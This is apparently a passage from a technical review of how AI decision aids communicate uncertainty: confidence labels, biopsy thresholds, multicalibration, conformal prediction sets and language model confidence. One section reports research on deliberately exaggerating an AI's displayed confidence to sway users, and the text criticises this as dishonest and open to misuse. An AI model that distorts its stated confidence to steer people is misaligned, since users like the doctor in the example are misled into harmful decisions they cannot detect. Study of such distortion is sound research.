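People adjusted to the AI's confidence in all three experiments, although Zhang and colleagues showed frequencies, Li and colleagues showed a percentage with a bar, and Fregosi and colleagues showed labels. The tasks also differed, so the results can't be used to rank the formats. Some more direct evidence comes from an experiment by Cao and colleagues on presenting uncertainty in skin cancer screening, described in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Frequencies helped people adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to favour whatever supported their first opinion. Age and familiarity with statistics also affected the quality of the joint decisions.

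Confidence labels such as "high" or "medium" are easy to read, and Fregosi and colleagues chose them because people interpret the same percentage differently. Researchers also differ, and 75% has counted as high confidence in one study and medium in another. A label hides this disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because the designer still has to decide where "high" begins. The doctor also can't see whether a case is just above that threshold or far above it.

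A range is the natural way to show uncertainty when the advice is a quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need. Rollwagen and colleagues tested this format with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants who plan shifts. A line showed the forecast for each day, and a shaded band around it showed a 95% prediction interval, which is meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. An information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

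The participants easily found the days when staffing needed attention, scoring 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly named ones. They scored only 0.31 when asked which days had the least certain forecasts of staff absences, and 0.38 when asked which had the most certain forecasts of care demand. Adding the band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. A chart of how last month's forecasts had turned out raised it to 4.4, though with 16 people the increase could be due to chance.

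Planners ought to feel less sure of a doubtful forecast, so lower confidence is not a bad result in itself. But they can plan extra cover for the doubtful days only if they can tell which days those are.

None of these displays distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so lesions A and B, both at 50%, would still look the same. A designer could add a second indicator for cases like lesion B, such as a note that the system was trained on few similar photographs, to prompt the doctor to ask a colleague with the right experience. Experiments that display a single score cannot show whether people would use this second indicator well. The ward managers had trouble with just one shaded band, which is a good reason to test the indicator on its intended users first.

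### Why "benign, 92%" can call for a biopsy

To choose an action, the doctor needs to consider how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as how likely the answer is to be right.

Suppose a missed melanoma is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so that they cost 20 and 1. If the probability of melanoma is $p$, sending the patient home has an expected cost of $20p$ and a biopsy has an expected cost of $1-p$. The biopsy is the better choice when

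$$20p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%.$$

Suppose the screen shows "benign, 92%", the other 8% is melanoma, and a needless biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed melanoma as 20. The doctor should do the biopsy, even though the lesion is very probably benign and the system may be perfectly calibrated. Over 100 such patients, a biopsy for everyone would mean 92 needless procedures and 92 units of harm, while sending everyone home would mean eight missed melanomas and 160 units.

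A doctor can't tell from the score alone whether the other 8% is melanoma. A system that distinguishes several diagnoses might display "ordinary mole, 92%" for a lesion with a 3% chance of being a melanoma and a 5% chance of being a wart. Sending that patient home has an expected harm of 0.6, compared with 0.97 for a biopsy, so the better decision changes even though the displayed confidence is the same. The probability of melanoma would be more useful to the doctor, because she can compare it with the 4.8% threshold.

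Given these stakes, she shouldn't rely on "benign" to send anyone home unless its confidence is above 95.2%. Many people would call 92% high confidence, so a label of "high" would hide that it falls below this threshold. Small calibration errors also matter more near the threshold than elsewhere on the scale. A five-point error changes the right action if the displayed risk is 8% and the true risk is 3%, but not if the displayed risk is 50%.

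### What the doctor knows and the system doesn't

Even a calibrated probability of melanoma can lead to a poor decision if the doctor has information that the system lacks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a doctor who has her own confidence before she sees the system's. They assume that a rational doctor follows a monotone rule, under which raising either confidence never changes her decision from treating to not treating. They prove that in some situations no monotone rule gives the best possible decisions, even though the system's scores are perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own judgement is informative.

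An invented example with 200 patients shows how this can happen. The system estimates a 40% chance of melanoma for half of them and a 60% chance for the other half. For each patient, the doctor is either worried about the mole or not before seeing the score.

| System's score | Doctor's first impression | Patients | Melanomas | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Not worried | 60 | 8 | 13% |
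| 40% | Worried | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 60% | Not worried | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 60% | Worried | 80 | 52 | 65% |

The scores are calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients at 40% have melanoma and 60 of the 100 at 60%. The doctor's worry is also informative, because 70% of the patients she worries about have melanoma, compared with 20% of the others. But among the patients she worries about, those with the lower score are at greater risk. When a mole looks alarming in the photograph, the doctor is usually worried by the same features that raised the score. When it looks harmless and she is worried anyway, she knows something the photograph doesn't show, perhaps that the mole has doubled in size since spring.

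Suppose she is allocating scarce same-day surgery slots, and she counts a wasted slot as a loss of 3 and a delay for a melanoma patient as a loss of 1. A slot is then worthwhile only when the chance of melanoma is above 75%, so only worried patients with a score of 40% should get one. The total loss under this policy is 92, with 24 from eight wasted slots and 68 from delays. But it seems perverse to operate at once on patients with the lower score while those with the higher score wait. Under a monotone rule, the best she can do is give nobody a slot, for a total loss of 100.

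Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the property that rules out such reversals human-alignment. If $A$ is the system's confidence that the patient has melanoma, $H$ the doctor's own confidence and $Y = 1$ means melanoma, the largest violation is

$$\max_{a \le a',\; h \le h'} \Bigl[\Pr(Y=1 \mid A=a, H=h) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid A=a', H=h')\Bigr].$$

In the example, it is 80% minus 65%, or 15 percentage points. Some monotone rule is optimal if there are no violations, and close to optimal if the violations are small.

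Developers can achieve alignment by applying multicalibration, with the doctor's levels of confidence as the groups. The system would ask for her impression first and then display 13%, 80%, 40% or 65% instead of the original two scores, and she could compare each figure with 75%. This requires her to record an opinion before seeing each score, and the developers need enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

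The practical importance of this result is less clear than its proof. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data from 471 people who had done four tasks with AI advice. On average, participants shifted towards the AI in line with its confidence, whatever they had first thought, as they would under a monotone rule. With advice, they separated the two possible answers better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities, which was also the task with almost no alignment violations. Because the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, the researchers advised caution about their conclusions.

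Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later ran their own experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated confidence that the drawn card was red, and could change their guess. By controlling which cards participants saw, the researchers made first impressions fit the AI's confidence well in two groups and badly in a third.

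Participants whose first guess was poor ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups. But the groups had seen differently biased samples of cards, which may explain some of that advantage. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same kinds of sample as the badly aligned group, but with the AI's confidence corrected by multicalibration. The correction nearly halved the largest violation but raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points.

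Alignment may help more over time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a decision-maker can learn the best policy more efficiently if alignment is perfect. It also reports that, with data from two experiments, assuming perfect alignment still helped when only a weaker form held.

### Exaggerating on purpose

If people don't make full use of honest scores, developers might be tempted to distort them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried distorting scores in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first collected answers from about 250 people on four tasks, such as identifying a painting's period or detecting sarcasm in an online comment. Participants answered by moving a pointer on a sliding scale, then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. They moved it again only about half the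 time.

From these data, the researchers trained a model of how people respond to advice, and used it to find the distortion that would lead to the most accurate final answers. If $p$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the displayed confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha L+\beta)}}, \quad\text{where}\quad L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the scores don't change, and a larger $\beta$ raises every score, but the recommended answer always stays the same. The researchers then showed new participants either the original or the exaggerated confidence, and those who saw the exaggerated version were more accurate on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up with British participants, the exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

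This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that overconfidence reduced people's gains. The results most likely differ because the advice on paintings was much better than the people receiving it. The advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, so almost anything that made them accept more of it would help. In the photograph experiment, the AI was only about five points better than people. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the benefit of exaggeration also depended on the quality of the advice, falling from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

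The obvious objection is that the display is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead users and that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. In the biopsy example, setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ changes "benign, 92%" to "benign, 97%", which puts the apparent risk of melanoma at 3%, below the 4.8% threshold. A doctor who reasons correctly from the displayed number now sends the patient home, and the expected loss rises from 0.92 to 1.6. The distortion was chosen to improve average accuracy, without regard to how much harm each kind of error does in her case, and she can't correct for it because she doesn't know about it.

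Telling a doctor that an AI's displayed confidence is exaggerated could lead her to reject more of its correct advice, as Li and colleagues' participants did when they learned that their AI was overconfident. Li and colleagues also worry about who would control such distortion, since a company could use it to steer people towards choices that harm them. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants had no chance to notice the exaggeration because they never learned whether their answers were right, but a doctor who used such a system for years might notice it.

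### Measuring reliance, and the trouble with hindsight

Zhang and colleagues used two measures of reliance. Agreement percentage is the share of cases in which the participant's final answer matches the model's. When participants can see the model's prediction, switch percentage is the share of disagreements in which they give up their own answer. Switch percentage is stricter because it excludes cases where the participant agreed with the model from the start. Neither measure accounts for whether the model's advice was right.

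Fregosi and colleagues measure both automation bias and conservatism bias. For automation bias, they take people who began with the right answer and received wrong advice, and divide the odds of following the advice by the odds of keeping their answer. The result was 0.14 when the wrong advice had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. For conservatism bias, they take people who began with a wrong answer and received correct advice, and divide the odds of keeping their answer by the odds of switching. The result was 0.54 on puzzles with fitting confidence labels and 6.29 on those with misleading ones, so few people switched when correct advice was shown with low confidence.

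They also report an overall appropriate reliance rate of 47% with fitting labels and 25% with misleading ones. This rate includes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, provided the person became more confident when both were right or less confident when both were wrong. The measures from Schemmer and colleagues described earlier leave such cases out, so they are not comparable with this rate.

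All these measures score a decision by its outcome, but a good decision can turn out badly. If a doctor biopsies all 100 patients with "benign, 92%", the lesion is benign in 92 cases, and each of those counts as under-reliance because the system was right and she acted against its advice. A colleague who sends everybody home is right in 92 cases and appears to use the system better, although her policy does more harm in total (160 units, compared with 92 for the first doctor).

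Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez avoided this problem in their card game by comparing each guess with the best guess for that pile and ignoring the card drawn. If 60% of a pile is red, "red" is the best guess, even though the drawn card will be black 40% of the time. They could score guesses this way only because they built the piles and knew the true probabilities. In a clinic, nobody knows the true probability for a single patient, but researchers can add up the harms of different policies over many patients, as in the biopsy example.

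### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, with a difference of $g = -0.23$ standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than people alone, at $g = 0.64$. The comparison with people alone may matter more to a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge for legal or ethical reasons.

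The losses came from experiments in which the AI was better than people, where the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). Where people were better, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). One study found both patterns. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the same kind of AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a person needs knowledge the model lacks.

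Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and experiments that didn't. This held whether they compared the human-AI combination with people alone or with whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference either, and they recommend that researchers give both topics less attention.

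That recommendation goes further than the result supports. The comparison is between experiments with different tasks and participants, and chance explains very little of the variation in their results. Averaging over calibrated and miscalibrated scores can also hide the effect of each. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the same display improved performance by 12 percentage points with calibrated scores and by about 7 with miscalibrated ones. The pooled experiments also used performance measures such as accuracy, error and quality. A display that led doctors to biopsy more lesions that were probably benign could save lives but reduce measured accuracy.

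## Showing several possible answers instead of one

A single answer with a confidence score, such as "ordinary mole, 92%", leaves out the alternatives. A prediction set is a list of possible answers, such as "ordinary mole or melanoma". Developers build these sets to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. A longer list suggests more uncertainty.

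Any system can reach full coverage by listing every diagnosis, but such a list would be useless. It is harder to keep the lists short and still know how often they leave out the correct diagnosis. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, does this for any model, even one with badly calibrated probabilities.

### Building a set from 19 past cases

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs some held-out cases with known diagnoses. Suppose the developers of the mole-reading system have 19 of them and will accept a 10% error rate, meaning that one set in ten may miss the true diagnosis.

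They run the model on each held-out case and look up the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. The case's score is one minus that probability. A melanoma to which the model gave 70% scores 0.30, and a melanoma to which it gave only 5% scores 0.95, so high scores mark the model's worst misses. The developers then sort the scores from smallest to largest and take one of them as the threshold. With $n$ held-out cases and an error rate of $\alpha$, its position in the order is

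$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Say the 18th smallest score is 0.85. For each new patient, the set contains every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

| Patient | Ordinary mole | Melanoma | Wart | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 7% | 3% | Ordinary mole |
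| Second | 50% | 38% | 12% | Ordinary mole, melanoma |

A 10% error rate requires at least nine held-out cases, and a 1% error rate requires at least 99. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the only safe set is the one that contains every possible answer.

This simple score can produce an empty set when the model is very unsure. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten diagnoses, each gets 10% and none reaches 15%. Other scores mostly avoid this problem. A popular method, regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), ranks the diagnoses from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the true one, with a penalty that discourages large sets. Its sets tend to grow as the model becomes less sure.

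### Why the true answer is in the set 90% of the time

The guarantee depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order in which the 19 held-out cases and the new patient could have arrived was equally likely.

If so, and if there are no ties, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores, counting from the smallest. The threshold is the 18th smallest held-out score. If the true diagnosis ranks 1st to 18th, at most 17 held-out scores are smaller, so its score is below the threshold and the set includes it. If it ranks 19th or 20th, at least 18 held-out scores are smaller, and the set leaves it out. The chance that the set includes the true diagnosis is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%.

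The argument holds however good the model is. A poor model gives low probabilities to true diagnoses, which raises the threshold and lengthens the sets, but coverage stays at 90%. The argument does require exchangeability, however. If the held-out cases come from a dermatology clinic and the new patients from a family practice, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee no longer holds, although some newer versions of the method are designed to adjust for such changes.

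The same method gives ranges for numerical forecasts. If a model forecasts how many nurses a ward will need, developers can score each held-out day by the size of the forecast's error. If the 18th smallest of 19 errors is three nurses, the range for a new day is the forecast plus or minus three. This range is equally wide every day. To make it wider on days when the forecast is less certain, developers can divide each error by the model's estimate of how large that error is likely to be.

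### An average over patients

90% coverage means that the sets include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients on average, though a doctor will naturally think that this patient's diagnosis has a 90% chance of being in the set. A system could reach 90% by always including the true diagnosis for nine patients out of ten and never for the tenth. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes call the guarantee "personalized", the same mistake as applying a 95% confidence level to one particular interval.

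The 90% coverage is also an average over the possible choices of held-out cases. The developers draw one batch and then use its threshold for years. The coverage their patients get will typically differ from 90% by six or seven percentage points if the batch has 19 cases, and by less than one point if it has 1,900.

Differences in coverage between groups can be much larger. In the invented family practice, where 2% of lesions are malignant, a system that displays the set "benign" for every lesion has 98% coverage and misses every cancer. As with calibration, a good average can hide poor results for a small group. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 837 of 900 light-skinned patients (93%) and 63 of 100 dark-skinned patients (63%), overall coverage is still 90%.

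No method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data are distributed, but developers can guarantee it for groups they name in advance. In the simplest version, they compute a separate threshold from each group's held-out cases, so that the set includes the correct diagnosis for 90% of dark-skinned patients, for example. With a separate threshold for each diagnosis, 90% of melanomas will have "melanoma" in the set. Like multicalibration, this takes more data. Nineteen melanomas are harder to collect than 19 lesions of any kind, and a stable threshold takes hundreds.

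### Sets against fixed lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from a list of answers whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. They recruited 450 people online and assigned each to one of three tasks. A third of the participants got no help, a third saw the model's three most probable answers, and a third saw a conformal set. To make the comparison fair, they measured how often the three-answer lists omitted the correct answer and then built conformal sets with the same error rate. They told participants how often the lists contained the correct answer, but not the probabilities or the order of the answers. Participants practised on 20 examples and could always choose an answer outside the set.

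In the table, effects are Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' accuracy.

| Task | Possible answers | Average conformal set | Effect compared with three-answer lists | Effect compared with no help | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects photographed from odd angles | 20 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 67% |
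| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 10 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 91% |

Conformal sets beat the fixed lists on all three tasks, by a medium amount. They helped most when they contained a single answer. A list that always has three answers can't show when the model assigns one of them a very high probability. Conformal sets were also shorter on average. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to both the varying length and the shorter average length, but their design cannot separate the two effects. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

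On the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people who had its help. People classified 59% of the comments correctly with conformal sets and 55% with the fixed lists, while the model alone classified 67% correctly. An organisation that cared only about accuracy on those tasks would have done better to use the model without people. On the photographs, which were shown for less than a quarter of a second, even people without help were more accurate than the model. But on objects the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with its sets than without them.

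Two smaller follow-ups suggest the same thing, though the researchers don't claim the results are statistically significant. A less efficient method lengthened the emotion sets from 2.5 answers to 2.8, and accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. When the researchers replaced the image model with one that was right 61% of the time, conformal sets lost much of their advantage because fewer of them contained a single answer.

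### Sets against ranked lists with scores

Fixed lists without scores are a weak baseline for judging prediction sets. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024; not the team that ran the census experiment), used stronger baselines. About 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories, and earned 25 cents for each correct label. One group had no advice. A second saw the model's top answer with its softmax score, a third saw its top ten answers with their scores, and a fourth saw a RAPS set with a nominal coverage of 95%. Four of each person's photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 had heavy artificial corruption, such as blur, snow or frost.

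The researchers also divided the images into easy and hard by the probability the model assigned to the true label, and then by the number of labels in each image's set. The last two columns of the table show their statistical estimates for hard corrupted images.

| Display | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Hard corrupted, shorter sets | Hard corrupted, longer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 53% | 38% | 24% | 52% |
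| Top answer | 74% | 59% | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten answers | 76% | 59% | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 73% | 63% | 45% | 51% |

On ordinary images, sets did no better than the ranked lists, and perhaps slightly worse. People using them were about as accurate as the model alone, at 73%. Long sets seemed to be the problem. On hard ordinary images, people with sets were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged eight labels and 53% when they averaged 51. Having the right label on the screen was often not enough, because in 60% of the wrong answers people gave with sets, the set had contained the correct label. (With the ten-answer lists, the figure was 80%.)

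On corrupted images, people were more accurate overall with sets, but only because sets helped on the hard images. On the easy ones, people were right about 80% of the time with sets, 86% with ten answers and 90% with one.

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that sets help with corrupted images especially when they are small, but in their results section that sets beat the ranked lists on hard corrupted images whatever their size. Both descriptions fit the figures because the benefit depends on what the sets are compared with. Shorter sets, which still averaged 30 labels, beat both ranked displays, and beat no advice by about 21 points. Longer sets, which averaged 91 labels, also beat the ranked displays, but people did just as well with no advice, so the main advantage of these sets was that they did less harm than the ranked lists.

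These results probably overstate how useful the sets would be in practice. Corrupting the images breaks exchangeability, so the 95% coverage guarantee no longer applied. Across all the images with these five kinds of corruption, coverage fell to between 72% and 91%. But the 40 corrupted images in the experiment happened to have 95% coverage, so participants used better sets than such a system would usually give them. The sets were also much longer than the top-ten lists. On the hard corrupted images, the sets included the correct answer 90% of the time, while the top ten answers included it only 60% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. Cresswell and colleagues had removed this kind of advantage by matching the coverage of the two displays they compared.

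Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested specialists, unlike the two earlier experiments. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, they asked 62 cardiologists to read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity in which different conditions can look alike. One group received a single diagnosis as advice and the other received a set of possible diagnoses. The set improved accuracy, particularly on complex cases ($d = 0.53$) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience ($d = 0.67$). Adding a written explanation that fitted the case improved accuracy further.

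This is the most relevant of the three results for a hospital, although the advice was simulated rather than produced by a working AI. It shows that doctors can make good use of a well-chosen list of alternatives, but not how cardiologists would cope with the lists from a working conformal system, which would sometimes be too long or leave out the true diagnosis.

### Making people choose from the set

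In all these experiments, people could choose an answer outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this arrangement with a strict system that accepts only answers from the set. In the study, 2,751 people made about 194,000 predictions about photographs with 16 possible labels. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could answer outside it.

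Under the strict system, anyone whose set lacks the true label is certain to be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why the free group still did worse. Its members sometimes found the true label when the set had missed it, but they more often got the answer wrong when the set contained it, because they weren't good enough at judging when to choose a label outside the set.

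Cresswell and colleagues' participants seem to have judged this better, at least in how often they chose from the conformal set. They did so in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases on the three tasks, almost exactly the coverage they had been told (94%, 92% and 98%). But these rates don't show whether they chose outside the set in the right cases, when it lacked the correct answer.

In a strict system, higher coverage can make people less accurate, because it lengthens the sets and makes the choice harder. Suppose sets with 90% coverage are short, and people pick the true label from 95% of the sets that contain it. They are then right 85.5% of the time. If 99% coverage requires much longer sets, and people pick the true label from only 80% of the sets that contain it, they are right about 79% of the time. The best coverage depends on the people using the system, so finding it requires testing.

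Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found a way to choose the coverage level with fewer trials. They assume that someone who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any shorter set that still contained it, and that someone who fails would also have failed with a longer one. Raising the coverage only adds labels, so each answer is evidence about several coverage levels. The level they found led to more accurate decisions than one based on a simplified mathematical model of how people choose.

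The case for strictness is much weaker in a clinic. The participants and the classifier had only the photograph, whereas a doctor may also know that a mole has doubled in size since spring. The family practice may also differ from the clinic that supplied the held-out cases, in which case the sets omit the correct diagnosis more often than their stated error rate. A strict system would stop the doctor from correcting either kind of error. As Hullman and colleagues point out, organisations often keep a person in charge because people can adapt when conditions change.

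### Two different patients, one set

Hullman and colleagues' more basic objection is that a prediction set doesn't show how likely its members are or how to choose among them. With the 15% cut-off from the worked example, a patient with a 16% chance of melanoma and an 84% chance of an ordinary mole gets the set "ordinary mole, melanoma", and so does a patient with the two figures reversed. A surgeon deciding whom to see first would want to tell the two patients apart.

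The lost information is also hard for a user to reconstruct. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, answers A, B and C are true in a half, a third and a sixth of all cases, and a set with 95% coverage contains B and C. One user might give B and C 50% each. Another might keep the usual 2:1 ratio between them and split 95% accordingly, which gives 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. Neither method is right in general, because the correct probabilities depend on how often each answer is true when this particular set appears, and users don't get that information.

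People use sets in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of participants given sets said they looked at the set first and then judged its members themselves. Another 23% said they formed their own opinion first and used the set to check it. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they would use sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out.

Using the set to rule out a diagnosis is risky. The first patient in the worked example has a 7% chance of melanoma, which is above the 4.8% threshold for a biopsy, but her set contains only "ordinary mole". A doctor who is reassured by the absence of melanoma will wrongly skip the biopsy, even though the set has exactly the stated coverage. The threshold for including a diagnosis in the set is the same for every diagnosis, and its calculation ignores the fact that leaving out melanoma is much worse than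 leaving out a wart.

### Planning for the worst answer in the set

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, offer a reply to the objection that a set doesn't say how to choose. They agree that calibrated probabilities are the right information for someone who wants the best result on average. But some people would rather have a result that is very unlikely to be bad. For them, Kiyani and colleagues prove, prediction sets are the right form, and there is a simple rule for using them. For each action, find the worst outcome that any diagnosis in the set could lead to, and then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad:

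$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a, y).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the patient's set of possible diagnoses, and $u(a,y)$ is the utility, or how good it is to take action $a$ when the true diagnosis is $y$. Suppose the set is "ordinary mole, melanoma" and the harms are the same as before. The worst outcome of sending the patient home is a missed melanoma (a harm of 20), and the worst outcome of a biopsy is a needless procedure (a harm of 1). The doctor should do the biopsy, and she doesn't need to know which diagnosis is more likely.

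Kiyani and colleagues define the cautious doctor's aim precisely. She wants a policy $a(x)$ and a promised minimum $\nu(x)$ for each patient, such that

$$\Pr\bigl[u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\bigr] \ge 1-\alpha,$$

with the promised minimum as high as possible on average. They prove two things about this aim. If all she knows is the set and its coverage, the worst-case rule gives the best protection against every distribution of patients consistent with that coverage. And if the developers design the sets for her purposes, she loses nothing by seeing only the set. The best policy that anyone could find with full knowledge of the probabilities is also a worst-case rule applied to some set.

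Those sets can look different from the ones in the worked example. The method picks an action and a minimum utility for each patient, then includes every diagnosis for which that action delivers at least the minimum. In the biopsy example, the worst outcome of a biopsy is that it was unnecessary. If the method picks a biopsy and sets the minimum at the utility of that outcome, the set contains all three diagnoses, however improbable a wart may be. If it picks sending the patient home and sets the minimum at the utility of doing so without harm, the set contains "ordinary mole" and "wart". A doctor who read these sets as lists of likely diagnoses would be puzzled, because they are closer to implicit recommendations.

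Kiyani and colleagues build such sets from real data by combining a model's probabilities with held-out cases. Their method keeps the usual coverage guarantee under exchangeability. In their own tests on medical diagnosis and product recommendation, it gave higher utility than other conformal methods at the same level of safety. However, developers must know the user's utilities in advance, and two doctors who weigh a missed melanoma differently would need different sets.

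The protection also covers only the diagnoses in the set. At an error rate of 10%, sending home the patient with a 7% chance of melanoma counts as safe because it has a 93% chance of doing no harm. It would still count as safe if a missed melanoma were 2,000 times as bad as a biopsy instead of 20. A lower error rate puts melanoma in her set but leads to too many biopsies. Suppose that a 1% error rate puts melanoma in the set of anyone with at least a 2% chance of it. The worst-case rule then recommends a biopsy for a patient with a 3% chance, although that is below the 4.8% threshold. For a doctor who wants to do the least harm over many patients, the probability of melanoma is more useful than either set.

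Hullman and colleagues accept that this kind of caution may be reasonable in medical diagnosis, but they doubt that coverage should come first. They suggest that designers could instead start from what the user needs, such as a limit on the harm from bad decisions or on the length of the list, and then get as much coverage as that limit allows.

A designer could also print a probability beside each answer in the set. That would answer the objection about ranking if the probabilities were calibrated, but when there are many possible answers, calibrating them takes far more data than fitting one threshold. The closest existing test is the part of Zhang and colleagues' experiment that used ordinary images, for which the model's scores were well calibrated. People were right 76% of the time with ten scored answers and 73% with sets that showed only the order.

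## How language models express uncertainty in words and numbers

The systems described so far choose from a fixed list of answers, so developers can attach a probability to each one. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes free text instead. If the doctor describes the mole to a chatbot and asks how soon the patient needs a biopsy, the reply may make a dozen claims over four paragraphs, all in the same fluent tone.

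Developers have three main ways to estimate how likely a language model's reply is to be wrong. They can look at the probabilities the model gave to its own words, ask the model for a confidence score, or ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

### Probabilities of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax turns the model's logits into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so generating text also produces a measure of uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) scores each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the average converts back to a probability of 71%, and the paper's display marks the word as 29% uncertain.

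These probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model may give melanoma nearly all its probability but divide it between "melanoma", "a melanoma" and "malignant melanoma", so that each phrase gets a low probability. Conversely, once the model has written "this looks like a Spitz", the next word is almost certain to be "naevus" (a Spitz naevus is a harmless mole), whether or not the lesion is one.

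Token probabilities can be far too high even when the answer is a single item from a list. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI must pick it out of 24 similar ones. Over 554 placements, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave its chosen piece an average probability of 97% but was right only 53% of the time. Temperature scaling, at a very high temperature of 16.5, reduced the expected calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16. Discrimination stayed weak, at 0.64 before scaling and 0.62 after. The researchers couldn't repeat the check on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 because they lacked access to those models' token probabilities.

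### A number from the model itself

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, but the number it gives is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper advocating a different kind of model, argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. That is a good reason to distrust the numbers until someone has checked them against the model's actual accuracy, but such checks have given mixed results.

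Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to distribute its belief over all the available puzzle pieces. Its average confidence in the piece it chose was 55%, close to its 53% accuracy. Discrimination was 0.65, about the same as for the token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that weaker models, which got only 16% to 29% of ten-option exam questions right, were overconfident. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their own token probabilities. The difference may come from the models or from how they were asked for their confidence, since spreading belief over 24 pieces forces a model to give the alternatives some weight.

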